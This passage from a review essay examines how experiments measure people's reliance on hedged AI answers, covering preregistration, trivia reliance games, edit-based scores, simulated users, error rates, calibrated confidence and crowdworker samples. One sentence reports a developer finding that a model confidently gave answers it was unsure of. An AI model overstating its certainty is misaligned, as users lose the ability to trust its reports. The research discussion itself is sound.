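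The danger is greater when researchers choose what to emphasise after seeing the data. The step-level results could support a paper about increased reliance (based on what people said they used), unchanged reliance (based on agreement) or growing self-doubt (based on confidence). Each paper would mislead readers about the experiment as a whole, even if it reported its own measure accurately.

Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and analyses before collecting data. Kim and colleagues preregistered all 13 of their measures and the rules by which they later excluded 252 of 656 responses. Readers can therefore see that the researchers did not invent the exclusion rules to improve the results, and that trusting intentions were one of 13 outcomes tested. Any of the 13 could still produce a positive result by chance. Researchers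 can reduce that risk by naming one main measure in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each. With ten measures, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%.

The model that Kim and colleagues had planned for link clicks did not fit properly in the impersonal-hedge group, because some people always clicked and many never did. They used a simpler model instead and explained why. It estimated click rates of 32.4% for unhedged replies and 33.0% for hedged ones, not a significant difference. They also added the separate, unplanned analysis of right and wrong AI answers, which they labelled as exploratory.

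A preregistered comparison can still be flawed. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues planned to compare the first conversation with the last to test whether a record of good advice made people more likely to follow an AI. The rate at which people followed it rose from 83% to 90%, which was not significant. The researchers then noted that the AI had argued for the right answer in about 80% of the first conversations but only about half of the last ones, which was a flaw in the plan because people may find right answers easier to accept. With a fairer starting point, the rise was from 74% to 90% and just significant (p = 0.04). A third analysis, which used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the AI was right, was not significant (p = 0.10). Because the researchers reported all three results and said which comparison they had planned, readers can see that the evidence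 for an effect is suggestive but depends on the choice of comparison.

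## What do trivia and yes/no questions leave out?

Most measures of reliance work best when a question has only a few possible answers and one of them is right. Researchers can score the answers automatically, and a participant can get through dozens of questions in a session. Researchers can also pick questions that few people can answer from memory, so that differences in knowledge don't hide the effect of the AI's wording.

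Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used all three advantages. They asked only about the capital cities that a trivia website ranked as hardest. Twenty-five participants each saw 106 questions with the beginning of an AI agent's reply, and chose either to rely on the agent or to look the answer up later. Those 25 people made 2,650 decisions, whereas Kim and colleagues needed 404 people to collect about 3,200 answers to their medical questions. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after both confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" and plain openings such as "The answer is", so leaving out a hedge had much the same effect as expressing confidence. After an unsure opening, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

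### The *REL-A.I.* experiments

In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues used the same game to test whether people respond differently to the same phrase in different contexts. They ran three experiments, each with 50 new participants who made 60 or 90 decisions. Participants gained or lost points when they relied on the agent and scored zero when they chose to look up the answer, but the points did not affect their pay.

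The openings were phrases that nine language models often produce. The researchers classed them as strong ("Undoubtedly it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") or weak ("It could be").

In the greeting experiment, a greeting raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.68%.

Another study compared an agent that usually sounded confident with one that usually sounded unsure. Both used the same moderate phrases in 20 of their 30 replies.

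| Opening phrase | Relied on the confident agent | Relied on the unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weak | not used | 9.6% |

(The paper's text gives 49% and 54% for the moderate phrases, which is the same five-point gap.) Participants rated the unsure agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident agent), and only 39.8% would work with it again, against 74%. Yet they relied on its moderate phrases more often, so a rating of the whole agent would have given the wrong idea of how people relied on these replies. A moderate phrase may sound reassuring from an agent that is usually unsure, but doubtful from one that is usually certain.

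The last experiment used five agents, each of which answered 18 questions on one subject. The table shows how often participants relied on them.

| Opening phrase | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Weak | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

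The strength of the phrase affected reliance far more than the subject did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the mathematical answers because they think of machines as good at calculation. But the mathematical questions may also have seemed harder to look up. Anyone can search for the meaning of the Jain term "ajiva", while checking whether a polynomial satisfies an Eisenstein criterion requires some knowledge of mathematics.

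The paper's significance tests make these results look more certain than they are. The test statistic for the five-point gap between the confident and unsure agents is 62, but with about 1,000 decisions per agent, it should be roughly 2.3 if the decisions were independent, which is significant but not overwhelming. The researchers seem to have resampled their data 1,000 times and treated each resampled average as a new observation, so more resampling would have made the statistic even larger. The evidence for the greeting effect is weaker. The design rules out most explanations other than the greeting, but a gap of 1.68 points in about 1,500 decisions per agent could easily be due to chance.

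Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, reanalysed the published results for the five subjects. They compared every pair of subjects at each strength of phrase. Only eight of the 30 comparisons showed a difference that chance could not readily explain, all between a mathematical subject and a non-mathematical one. This supports the original paper's main conclusion about subjects, but not any finer ranking. The analysis is approximate because the published results don't include individual participants' decisions.

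### What hiding the answer does

Participants never saw an answer, so they could not recognise it, find it implausible or be persuaded by an explanation. Two agents that used different phrases for the same question differed only in their phrasing, which isolates how people interpret a phrase like "I'm pretty sure".

Hiding the answer also removes most of what people judge when they read a reply. The choice in the game is closer to deciding whether to ask someone for help than to deciding whether to believe what they said. Overreliance in the usual sense cannot occur, because participants can't accept a wrong answer they haven't seen. Participants could also choose to look an answer up, but they never had to carry out the search, so that option took no effort.

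These features probably exaggerate the effect that weak hedges have in real use. Participants relied on the unsure agent's weak phrases only 9.6% of the time. In the medical experiment, participants could read the whole reply, and they agreed with 73.4% of the replies that began with a first-person hedge. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the medical participants had to answer yes or no and would often have matched the AI anyway. To measure the effect of hiding the answer, researchers would have to show it to a random half of the participants in the same game.

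### How ordinary use differs

People usually bring their own questions to an assistant. They know why they want the answer and often know something about the subject, whereas a participant assigned a trivia question may not care about it. People also choose the wording of their questions, which affects the reply.

An AI's reply is often several paragraphs long and only partly correct. *U-Lens* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation, in which eighteen regular users of language models read long replies and prepared a more reliable version for someone else to use. They could check only a limited number of statements, so they had to choose which ones most needed checking. Suppose a reply contains ten statements, two of them wrong, and a participant checks three and corrects one of the errors. This person has relied on the AI for nine statements and overrelied on one of them,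 which a single score for accepting or rejecting the whole reply could not record.

Users can also check other sources and ask the AI follow-up questions. The main effect of a hedge may be to prompt them to ask what the AI is unsure about.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement rate and switch fraction stop working under these conditions. Both assume that advice arrives at one moment and that the person then accepts or rejects it. In a long conversation, the AI may influence how someone thinks about a problem well before it recommends anything. The person may also accept part of a reply and reject the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts an AI's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. Neither measure can answer this, because both are calculated only from the options people choose.

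The argument is strongest for tasks such as writing and planning, which have no single answer to compare. It is weaker for factual questions, because someone may discuss a medical question with an AI for ten minutes and still end with a yes or a no, which researchers can compare with the AI's last answer. The agreement rate would still be informative, although it would not show how the person reached that answer.

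### Measuring edits, sessions and later outcomes

For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, convert this into a reliance score:

reliance = 1 − (edits ÷ number of words in the longer text)

If someone replaces 20 words of a 100-word draft, the score is 0.8. Someone who changes nothing scores 1. (Martin-Boyle and colleagues first remove common words such as "the" and treat different forms of a word as the same, so that trivial edits don't count.)

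The score can understate or overstate how much a person relied on the AI. If a person keeps all 100 words of the draft and adds 100 more, the score is 0.5, even though they accepted everything the AI wrote. If they only change "increases" to "decreases", the score is 0.99, even though they reversed the draft's main finding. The score also doesn't count checking a sentence and rightly leaving it unchanged.

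Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the measure with 26 researchers at NASA, who edited two AI-written drafts about scientific papers. They had ordinary source citations for one draft and PaperTrail for the other, an interface that marks claims the papers don't support and findings the AI left out. PaperTrail significantly lowered trust in the AI, from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but reliance scores did not differ significantly (0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail).

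The researchers take this as evidence that people grew warier without changing their behaviour. That is plausible, since more than half of the participants complained of too little time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But another participant questioned the chatbot to verify the draft and made no edits. This person counts the same under the formula as someone who submitted the draft unread. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know which passages were wrong and whether people corrected them.

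Ibrahim and colleagues also propose tracking how much people adopt from an AI over a session. Suppose someone plans a holiday with an AI that makes ten suggestions in each of three replies. They adopt two suggestions from the first reply, five from the second and nine from the third. The finished plan contains 16 of the 30 suggestions, but that total doesn't show how quickly the person came to accept almost every suggestion. If the AI had hedged in its second reply, researchers could also see whether the person became more selective in the third.

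Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, come close to this approach. They had 77 people use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip, and planted plausible errors in its replies. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. People whose final work contained more of the errors tended to skip the instructions at the start and paste whole sections. Those who caught more errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

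Some people suspected an error, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway. Their final answers would look the same as those of people who never suspected anything, but researchers can tell the two groups apart from a log of the session. A hedge might help the first group by confirming their suspicion, while the second group might first need a reason to be suspicious.

These patterns are correlations, so they don't show that pasting causes overreliance. Someone in a hurry might both paste more and check less. The researchers also set the time limits so that participants would need the chatbot's help, and told them to use it or risk lower pay. The study can therefore show how people work with an AI they have to use, but not whether they would have chosen to use it.

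Some effects appear only after the conversation ends, so for career or relationship advice, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring what happened days or weeks later. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 people in the UK in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal matters reported following the AI's advice.

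That figure needs a baseline, just as agreement does, and 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice from the chatbot. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better estimate of what the personal conversations added, although it compares different kinds of advice. Both percentages depend on people's memory and honesty, since nobody observed what they did.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed personal matters felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Detecting this short-lived harm required measuring well-being at both times.

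Later outcomes are also harder to attribute to reliance. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who didn't, but this was also true in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change may have been more likely to follow advice and to feel better. An experiment on hedging could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hedged or unhedged advice and comparing the two groups in full, whether or not people followed the advice.

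### Fixed replies and live conversation

Many experiments don't use a live AI. About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI's advice. Others, including the medical experiment, used real replies that the researchers had collected beforehand.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured how accuracy changes when people talk to the AI themselves. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard test of language models. For each question, they recorded how often the AI alone, people alone and people who had chatted with the AI answered correctly. The main study recruited 650 online participants and used two models, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked.

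The AI's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to the accuracy of people who used it. Across subjects and models, the two differed by an average of 10 percentage points when the AI could answer in its own words, and by 21 points when it had to answer with a single letter, as many tests require. When tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people who went straight to GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people who went straight to Llama. Among people who answered on their own before using the AI, the gap was 5 points.

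Using a fixed reply assumes that the user enters the question almost word for word, the AI answers, and the user submits that answer. Only 34% of conversations followed this pattern. Users often left out information or asked a related question instead.

To measure reliance in a live experiment, researchers have to compare people's decisions with the replies they actually received. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that people got wrong after using it. GPT-4o had given these people the right answer in only 36% of the conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. With Llama, users had received the right answer in only 23% of such conversations. Most of these errors were therefore not underreliance, because the AI hadn't given people a right answer to reject.

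Conversation also corrected mistakes. People reached the right answer on some questions that the AI nearly always got wrong alone. In almost half of these cases, the AI had given them the right answer, so something in the way they asked must have helped. In other cases, people rejected the AI's wrong answer. An experiment with fixed replies can detect these rejections, but not whether the way people ask helps the AI answer correctly.

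*ChatBench* still differs from ordinary use, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants answered 13 assigned questions in a row. The researchers also limited the number of college-level mathematics questions, because people in pilot sessions found them too hard and tended to accept the AI's first answer with little discussion, even though they could keep chatting.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the UK either read a 200-word message by an AI about a political issue or discussed the issue with it. With GPT-4o, conversation changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points more than the message did (41% more). With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52% more).

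The advantage of conversation may not hold in every setting. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) found no significant difference between a chatbot and a single AI-written message in how much they increased people's intention to be screened. However, its estimates were too imprecise to show that the two were equally effective.

Both studies measured opinions or intentions, and neither tested hedging. They give some reason to expect people to rely more on a live assistant than on a prewritten reply, but they don't show whether a hedge would reduce reliance more or less with a live assistant. The effect could go either way, because a user who asks the assistant why it is unsure may get a good reason for caution or a fluent explanation that removes the doubt.

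### Can simulated users fill the gap?

Live experiments are expensive, so researchers have tried simulating users with language models. Wang and Hu tested this on the *REL-A.I.* experiment with five subjects. They gave several models the published questions and the beginnings of the agents' replies, and asked them to choose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up.

The models behaved very differently from people and from each other. The smallest looked up every answer. Another relied on weak phrases 66% to 93% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 6% to 15% for people. A second test used larger models and the probabilities they assigned to each option. The best model's reliance rates were still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

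That model's estimates of the differences between subjects were wrong by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming that subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human experiment of the same size would differ from the first by about 3.5 points.

One larger model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and phrase in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. But most of that ordering comes from people relying more on strong phrases than moderate ones, and more on moderate ones than weak ones, which a researcher could easily predict without a simulation. The models were also far weaker than the best ones of 2026, which may do better. Wang and Hu had to guess which phrase had accompanied each question, because the original researchers had not published that information.

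Training a simulator on real conversations helps, but not enough. Chang and colleagues found that their untrained simulator overestimated people's accuracy because it did not make human mistakes. After they trained it on part of the *ChatBench* data, the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. However, Llama's accuracy when answering alone already correlated at 0.61 with real users' accuracy.

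Studies of AI agents that carry out tasks for people have found similar problems with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. A simulator with these faults would be a poor test of hedging, because researchers need to know whether repeated hedges annoy people enough that they ignore them or give up.

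Simulations may be more useful for suggesting what to test with people. In another test, Wang and Hu kept each question the same but changed the agent's stated specialty. One model relied on strong phrases 13.3 points more often when the specialty matched the question. The human experiment could not have detected such an effect, because each agent answered questions only in its own subject. Researchers would need to repeat the test with people to learn whether they respond the same way.

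### The case for simple tasks

Simple tasks can make it easier to identify why a hedge changes people's accuracy. In a live conversation, the final answer depends on how the person asks, what the AI replies and whether the person accepts the reply, and a hedge can affect all three. If people become more accurate, they may have asked better questions or judged the replies better. If an experiment fixes the question and the AI's answer and varies only the hedge, any difference between groups must come from how people responded to the hedge.

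Realistic tasks also introduce factors that the experiment isn't meant to study. Participants in the *PaperTrail* experiment complained that the system was slow, and delays stopped some from using it properly. When the reliance scores barely changed, the researchers could not tell whether people had no use for the extra information, had no time to act on it or were still learning the interface. There are fewer possible explanations when an experiment with a trivia game finds no difference.

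This defence applies more to the direction of an effect than to its size. If people treat "I'm pretty sure" differently after a run of confident replies, they have probably formed an expectation of the agent, and users of a real assistant could form one too. But the five-point gap comes from a game in which the phrase was almost the only information people had. The phrase might matter much less if they could also read a full answer.

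Researchers can keep some of the control of a simple task in a live conversation. Liu and colleagues chose the errors in advance but let participants question the chatbot freely. An experiment on hedging could also let people ask their own questions, while software adds a hedge to the replies that a random half of them receive. Researchers could compare the groups cleanly on the first reply, because both would have been treated the same until then. After that, people who had seen the hedge might ask different questions and get different answers. Comparing the groups at the end would still show the hedge's total effect, but finding out how much of it came from the words themselves would require something closer to the trivia game.

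## Does it matter how often the AI is wrong and where it hedges?

In many experiments on hedging, the AI is wrong half the time. It was wrong on four of the eight questions in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* used the same proportion. Schemmer and colleagues chose hotel reviews so that the AI was right on half. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, set their AI's accuracy at 50%, and Jones and colleagues gave one group an advisor that was right in two of the first four conversations.

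### Why researchers make half the answers wrong

An experiment on overreliance needs wrong answers for people to accept or reject. Suppose 100 people each work through eight questions, and the AI hedges on half of its answers. If half of the answers are wrong, the researchers collect 400 responses to wrong answers, 200 with a hedge and 200 without. They can then estimate how much hedging changes the rate at which people accept wrong answers, to within about 10 percentage points. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, they collect 20 responses of each kind, and the margin of error grows to about 30 points, which is too wide to detect most of the effects in this field.

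A 50% error rate also means that people who always agree with the AI do no better than guessing on two-option questions. Li and Steyvers chose this rate because anyone who does better must have used other information.

The drawback is that such an AI is useless as an advisor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70–75% reliable. The AI in the medical experiment was well below that range, so the finding that people were more accurate without it is weak evidence about better assistants. Kim and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

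Whether a behaviour looks like a fault can also depend on how often the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. People who had access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", and the answers they gave instead were more often incorrect. If the advice had been right 95% of the time, replacing "I don't know" with the AI's answer would usually have been sensible.

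### How often are real assistants wrong?

Developers publish some error rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In a 2025 test on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, 11.6% from the main version of GPT-5 and 4.8% from its slower reasoning version. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, reports 5.8% for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. The GPT-5 reasoning model's rate in that test was 7.3%, not 4.8%, so figures from the two tests are not comparable.

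More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which models were likely to fail, and warns that the error rates do not represent typical conversations.

Error rates also vary with the task and with how readily a model declines to answer. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by more than 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but by about 30% on the other two sets of prompts. Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5.1 had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined fewer than Mythos 5 did and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

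These percentages are not exactly comparable to the 50% in an experiment, because a long reply with one major error differs from a wrong yes or no. They still differ from 50% by enough to change how a hedge affects people's accuracy.

### The same hedges at different error rates

Consider an invented experiment with two-option questions. A hedging policy reduces the acceptance of wrong answers by 15 percentage points and of right answers by 5. If the AI is right with probability p, the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is:

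15(1 − p) − 5p

| AI's accuracy | Gain from rejecting wrong answers | Loss from rejecting right answers | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | +5 |
| 75% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 4.75 | −4 |

Results from an experiment with a 50% error rate would support this policy, even though it would make users of a highly accurate assistant worse off. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, hedges improve accuracy only if they reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than 19 times as much as acceptance of right ones.

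Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one may matter more to users. For every 1,000 answers from an AI that is 95% accurate, the policy stops users from accepting 7.5 wrong answers but leads them to reject 47.5 right ones. It would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

The calculation assumes that people react the same way however often the AI is wrong. If they don't, researchers can't reweight results from an experiment with a 50% accurate AI to predict a hedge's effect when the AI is 95% accurate.

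### Do people react differently when errors are rare?

People are worse at catching rare errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling examples to train AI systems missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one study, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the examples. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an automation experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error in systems that fail once in ten million hours, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

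People would therefore probably accept more of an accurate assistant's wrong answers than in an experiment with a 50% error rate. A hedge could then help more, and a rare hedge may stand out more. But people who have learned that the assistant is almost always right may ignore the hedge. None of these studies tested hedging, so they give good reason to doubt the assumption but don't show whether hedges help more or less when the assistant is usually right.

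People's reactions can change only if they have some idea of how accurate the AI is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected how often they changed their predictions to match the model's. The experiments by Jones and colleagues show that accuracy is difficult to observe without being shown the right answers. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in the final conversation, where it always argued against their own.

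| AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants saw the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. The two columns come from experiments run at different times, but in a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, the record also mattered only when participants saw the right answers.

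Kim and colleagues did not show participants the right answer after each question, so many may not have realised that half of the AI's replies were wrong. If so, they may have reacted much as they would have to a few replies from a more accurate assistant. The assumption that reactions stay the same is therefore more plausible for participants in a short experiment without feedback than for people who have used an assistant for months and seen how its answers turned out.

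However, people can notice some mistakes by themselves. In the experiment without feedback, the AI's first argument against an answer participants had felt very confident about succeeded 88% of the time when the AI was right and 54% when it was wrong. In the final conversation, about the question participants were least sure of, the AI was equally persuasive whether right or wrong.

Noticing one mistake can make people more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, one participant failed a task, suspected a trap and "checked more thoroughly in the second round". Mistakes on easy tasks may matter more. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. Two experiments with the same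 error rate could therefore produce different levels of reliance if the AI in one of them made its errors on questions that participants found easy.

Instructions also affect what people notice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning later reported detecting errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. A warning at the start of an experiment could make participants more alert than ordinary users and so reduce the effect of a hedge.

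Researchers can study rare errors without collecting thousands of answers from each group. They could show every participant a long run of correct replies and then one wrong reply, which would be hedged for a random half of them. Each person would contribute only one response to a mistake, but that response would come after experience with an accurate assistant. The researchers would also have to hedge some correct replies at random to measure how much hedging reduces reliance on them.

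Another option is to select questions on which a real model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions and found that people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Selecting questions this way provides many genuine mistakes, but the result applies to difficult questions, which may be a small part of what users ask.

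### Random hedges and informative hedges

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so question difficulty could not explain their results. Random placement also let them avoid assuming a level of calibration or choosing one method of estimating uncertainty.

Because the hedges were placed at random, any improvement in accuracy had to come from something other than their placement, such as participants' own knowledge or extra checking. The experiment therefore measures the effect of hedging language, but not the benefit of hedging where the AI is likely to be wrong.

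Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 nevertheless thought the AI hedged because it had trouble with that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. They answered only eight questions and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. Users who saw such hedges for months might discover that the hedges meant nothing and start ignoring them.

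An invented example shows how the effect of hedging depends on which answers the AI hedges and how often it is wrong. Suppose people accept hedged answers 20 percentage points less often than unhedged ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. An informative policy hedges 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A random policy hedges the same number of answers, chosen at random. The table gives results per 1,000 two-option questions.

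| AI's accuracy | Placement of hedges | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Change in people's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Random | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 50% | Informative | 400 | 50 | +70 |
| 95% | Random | 7 | 128 | −24 |
| 95% | Informative | 40 | 95 | −11 |

Informative hedges do better than random ones at both levels of accuracy. But when the AI is right 95% of the time, even they make people less accurate, because 70% of the hedged answers are right. The AI detects its mistakes as well as it did at the lower accuracy, but it makes far fewer of them. These hedges can still help if they lead people to check an answer instead of rejecting it, so an experiment with an accurate AI should let participants check answers.

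Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied confidence scores that did track correctness. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 made-up questions. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong.

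Dhuliawala and colleagues call these scores calibrated, but an answer shown with 60% confidence was always right, while under strict calibration it would have been right 60% of the time. The scores were such a clear signal that someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 91% of the answers correctly. Participants who saw this pattern throughout judged 89% correctly.

Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more normal ones. After the mistakes, this group bet an average of 5 cents and judged only 78% of answers correctly. The group that saw no such mistakes bet an average of 7 cents. Five right answers with low confidence reduced bets less. Confident mistakes about mathematics also lowered bets on trivia answers, and vice versa.

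A follow-up varied the number of confident mistakes. Participants later earned 207 cents on average if they had seen none, 158 if they had seen five and 118 if they had seen nine. Those who had seen five eventually judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the group that had seen none, but they continued to bet less. An experiment that places hedges at random can't detect this kind of damage, because the AI's confidence is never a reliable sign that it is right.

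Li and Steyvers tested whether people could learn to correct for misleading confidence. Their 200 participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. After each of the 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

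When the AI was systematically overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the final 86% in a group whose AI was not overconfident. People did much worse when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them were right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials.

Such reversals may occur outside the laboratory. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier findings that models answering in English were less accurate when they expressed certainty. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The lack of a hedge may therefore be a poor sign that an answer is right.

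Both sets of experiments probably overstate how well people use informative confidence scores, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well, and participants received immediate feedback and had almost no other information to use. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI partners, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The quality of the AI's explanation changed how much its confidence mattered.

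*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is closer to real use in this respect because it showed GPT-4o-mini's own uncertainty estimates and did not select replies by how good those estimates were. Its results therefore reflect the weaknesses of a real model's estimates. They also depend on that model, so participants might have behaved differently if the same display had shown better estimates.

### What can replies from older models still show?

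Kim and colleagues collected their replies in July 2023. Jones and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Both experiments were published after newer models had replaced the ones they used, and this will remain common as long as developers release models faster than researchers can run and publish experiments.

Old replies can still provide good evidence about wording. Kim and colleagues compared people who read the same text with and without a hedge, so the age of the text can't explain the difference between the groups. Readers in 2026 may react differently, because they have more experience with AI and may expect it to be right more often. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment with the original replies, which Kim and colleagues published.

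An old experiment is a poor guide to how often users accept mistakes today. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be on harder questions or come with more convincing explanations. If so, people would find them harder to detect than the mistakes in the 2023 replies, and a hedge that made people think again would help less unless they could also check the answer.

Live conversations are harder to repeat than fixed replies. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for whichever answer they had assigned, so the AI's record did not depend on the model's own accuracy, but its persuasiveness still depended on the model. Others can examine what the AI wrote in the published transcripts, but nobody can now have new participants talk to the same model. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would test whether people still need feedback to notice a bad record, although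 a change in the 61% or 89% could come from either the model or the participants.

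## Can paid crowdworkers with little at stake stand in for real users?

Many experiments on hedging recruit crowdworkers, who complete short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Few of these workers have any training in the subject they are asked about. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people who knew the subject or had experience with AI.

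Whether novices are the right participants depends on who will use the AI. Most people who ask a consumer chatbot about a drug's side effects have no medical training, so a sample of doctors would misrepresent how these users respond to a hedge. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* excluded people with medical jobs, partly so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge. But novices are a poor substitute for radiologists in a test of software that reads scans, because they can't spot mistakes that a radiologist would notice.

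Crowdworkers also differ from the general public. Compared with US census data, Kim and colleagues' participants were younger, better educated and more likely to be white. About 74% had at least a four-year degree. On average, they used language models only a few times a month in September 2023, so they had less practice interpreting an assistant's hedges than daily users.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* recruited only people with a degree, some experience with language models and basic familiarity with data analysis. The researchers wanted participants who could understand the uncertainty displays, but many real users find percentages confusing. The experiment may therefore understate how often ordinary users would misread the displays.

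A narrow sample can still support a fair comparison between groups, because researchers assign the same kind of people to each. The result is misleading only when a hedge affects people outside the sample differently than those in it.

### Who is left after exclusions?

Researchers discard many of the responses they pay for. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 responses (38%), and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* excluded 83 of 275 participants (30%). The table shows why Kim and colleagues excluded responses, many of which had more than one fault.

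| Fault | Responses |
|---|---|
| Could not reliably recall which questions they had answered | 180 |
| Gave off-topic or duplicate written answers | 101 |
| Gave the same answer to every question | 86 |
| Finished in under five minutes | 21 |
| Answered a hidden question that only a bot would see | 1 |

At first, Kim and colleagues accepted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which depends on past performance. They excluded 5 of the 101 responses from these workers. After a week they had too few participants, so they dropped the requirement and then excluded 247 of the next 555 responses. About three-quarters of the final sample came from this second group.

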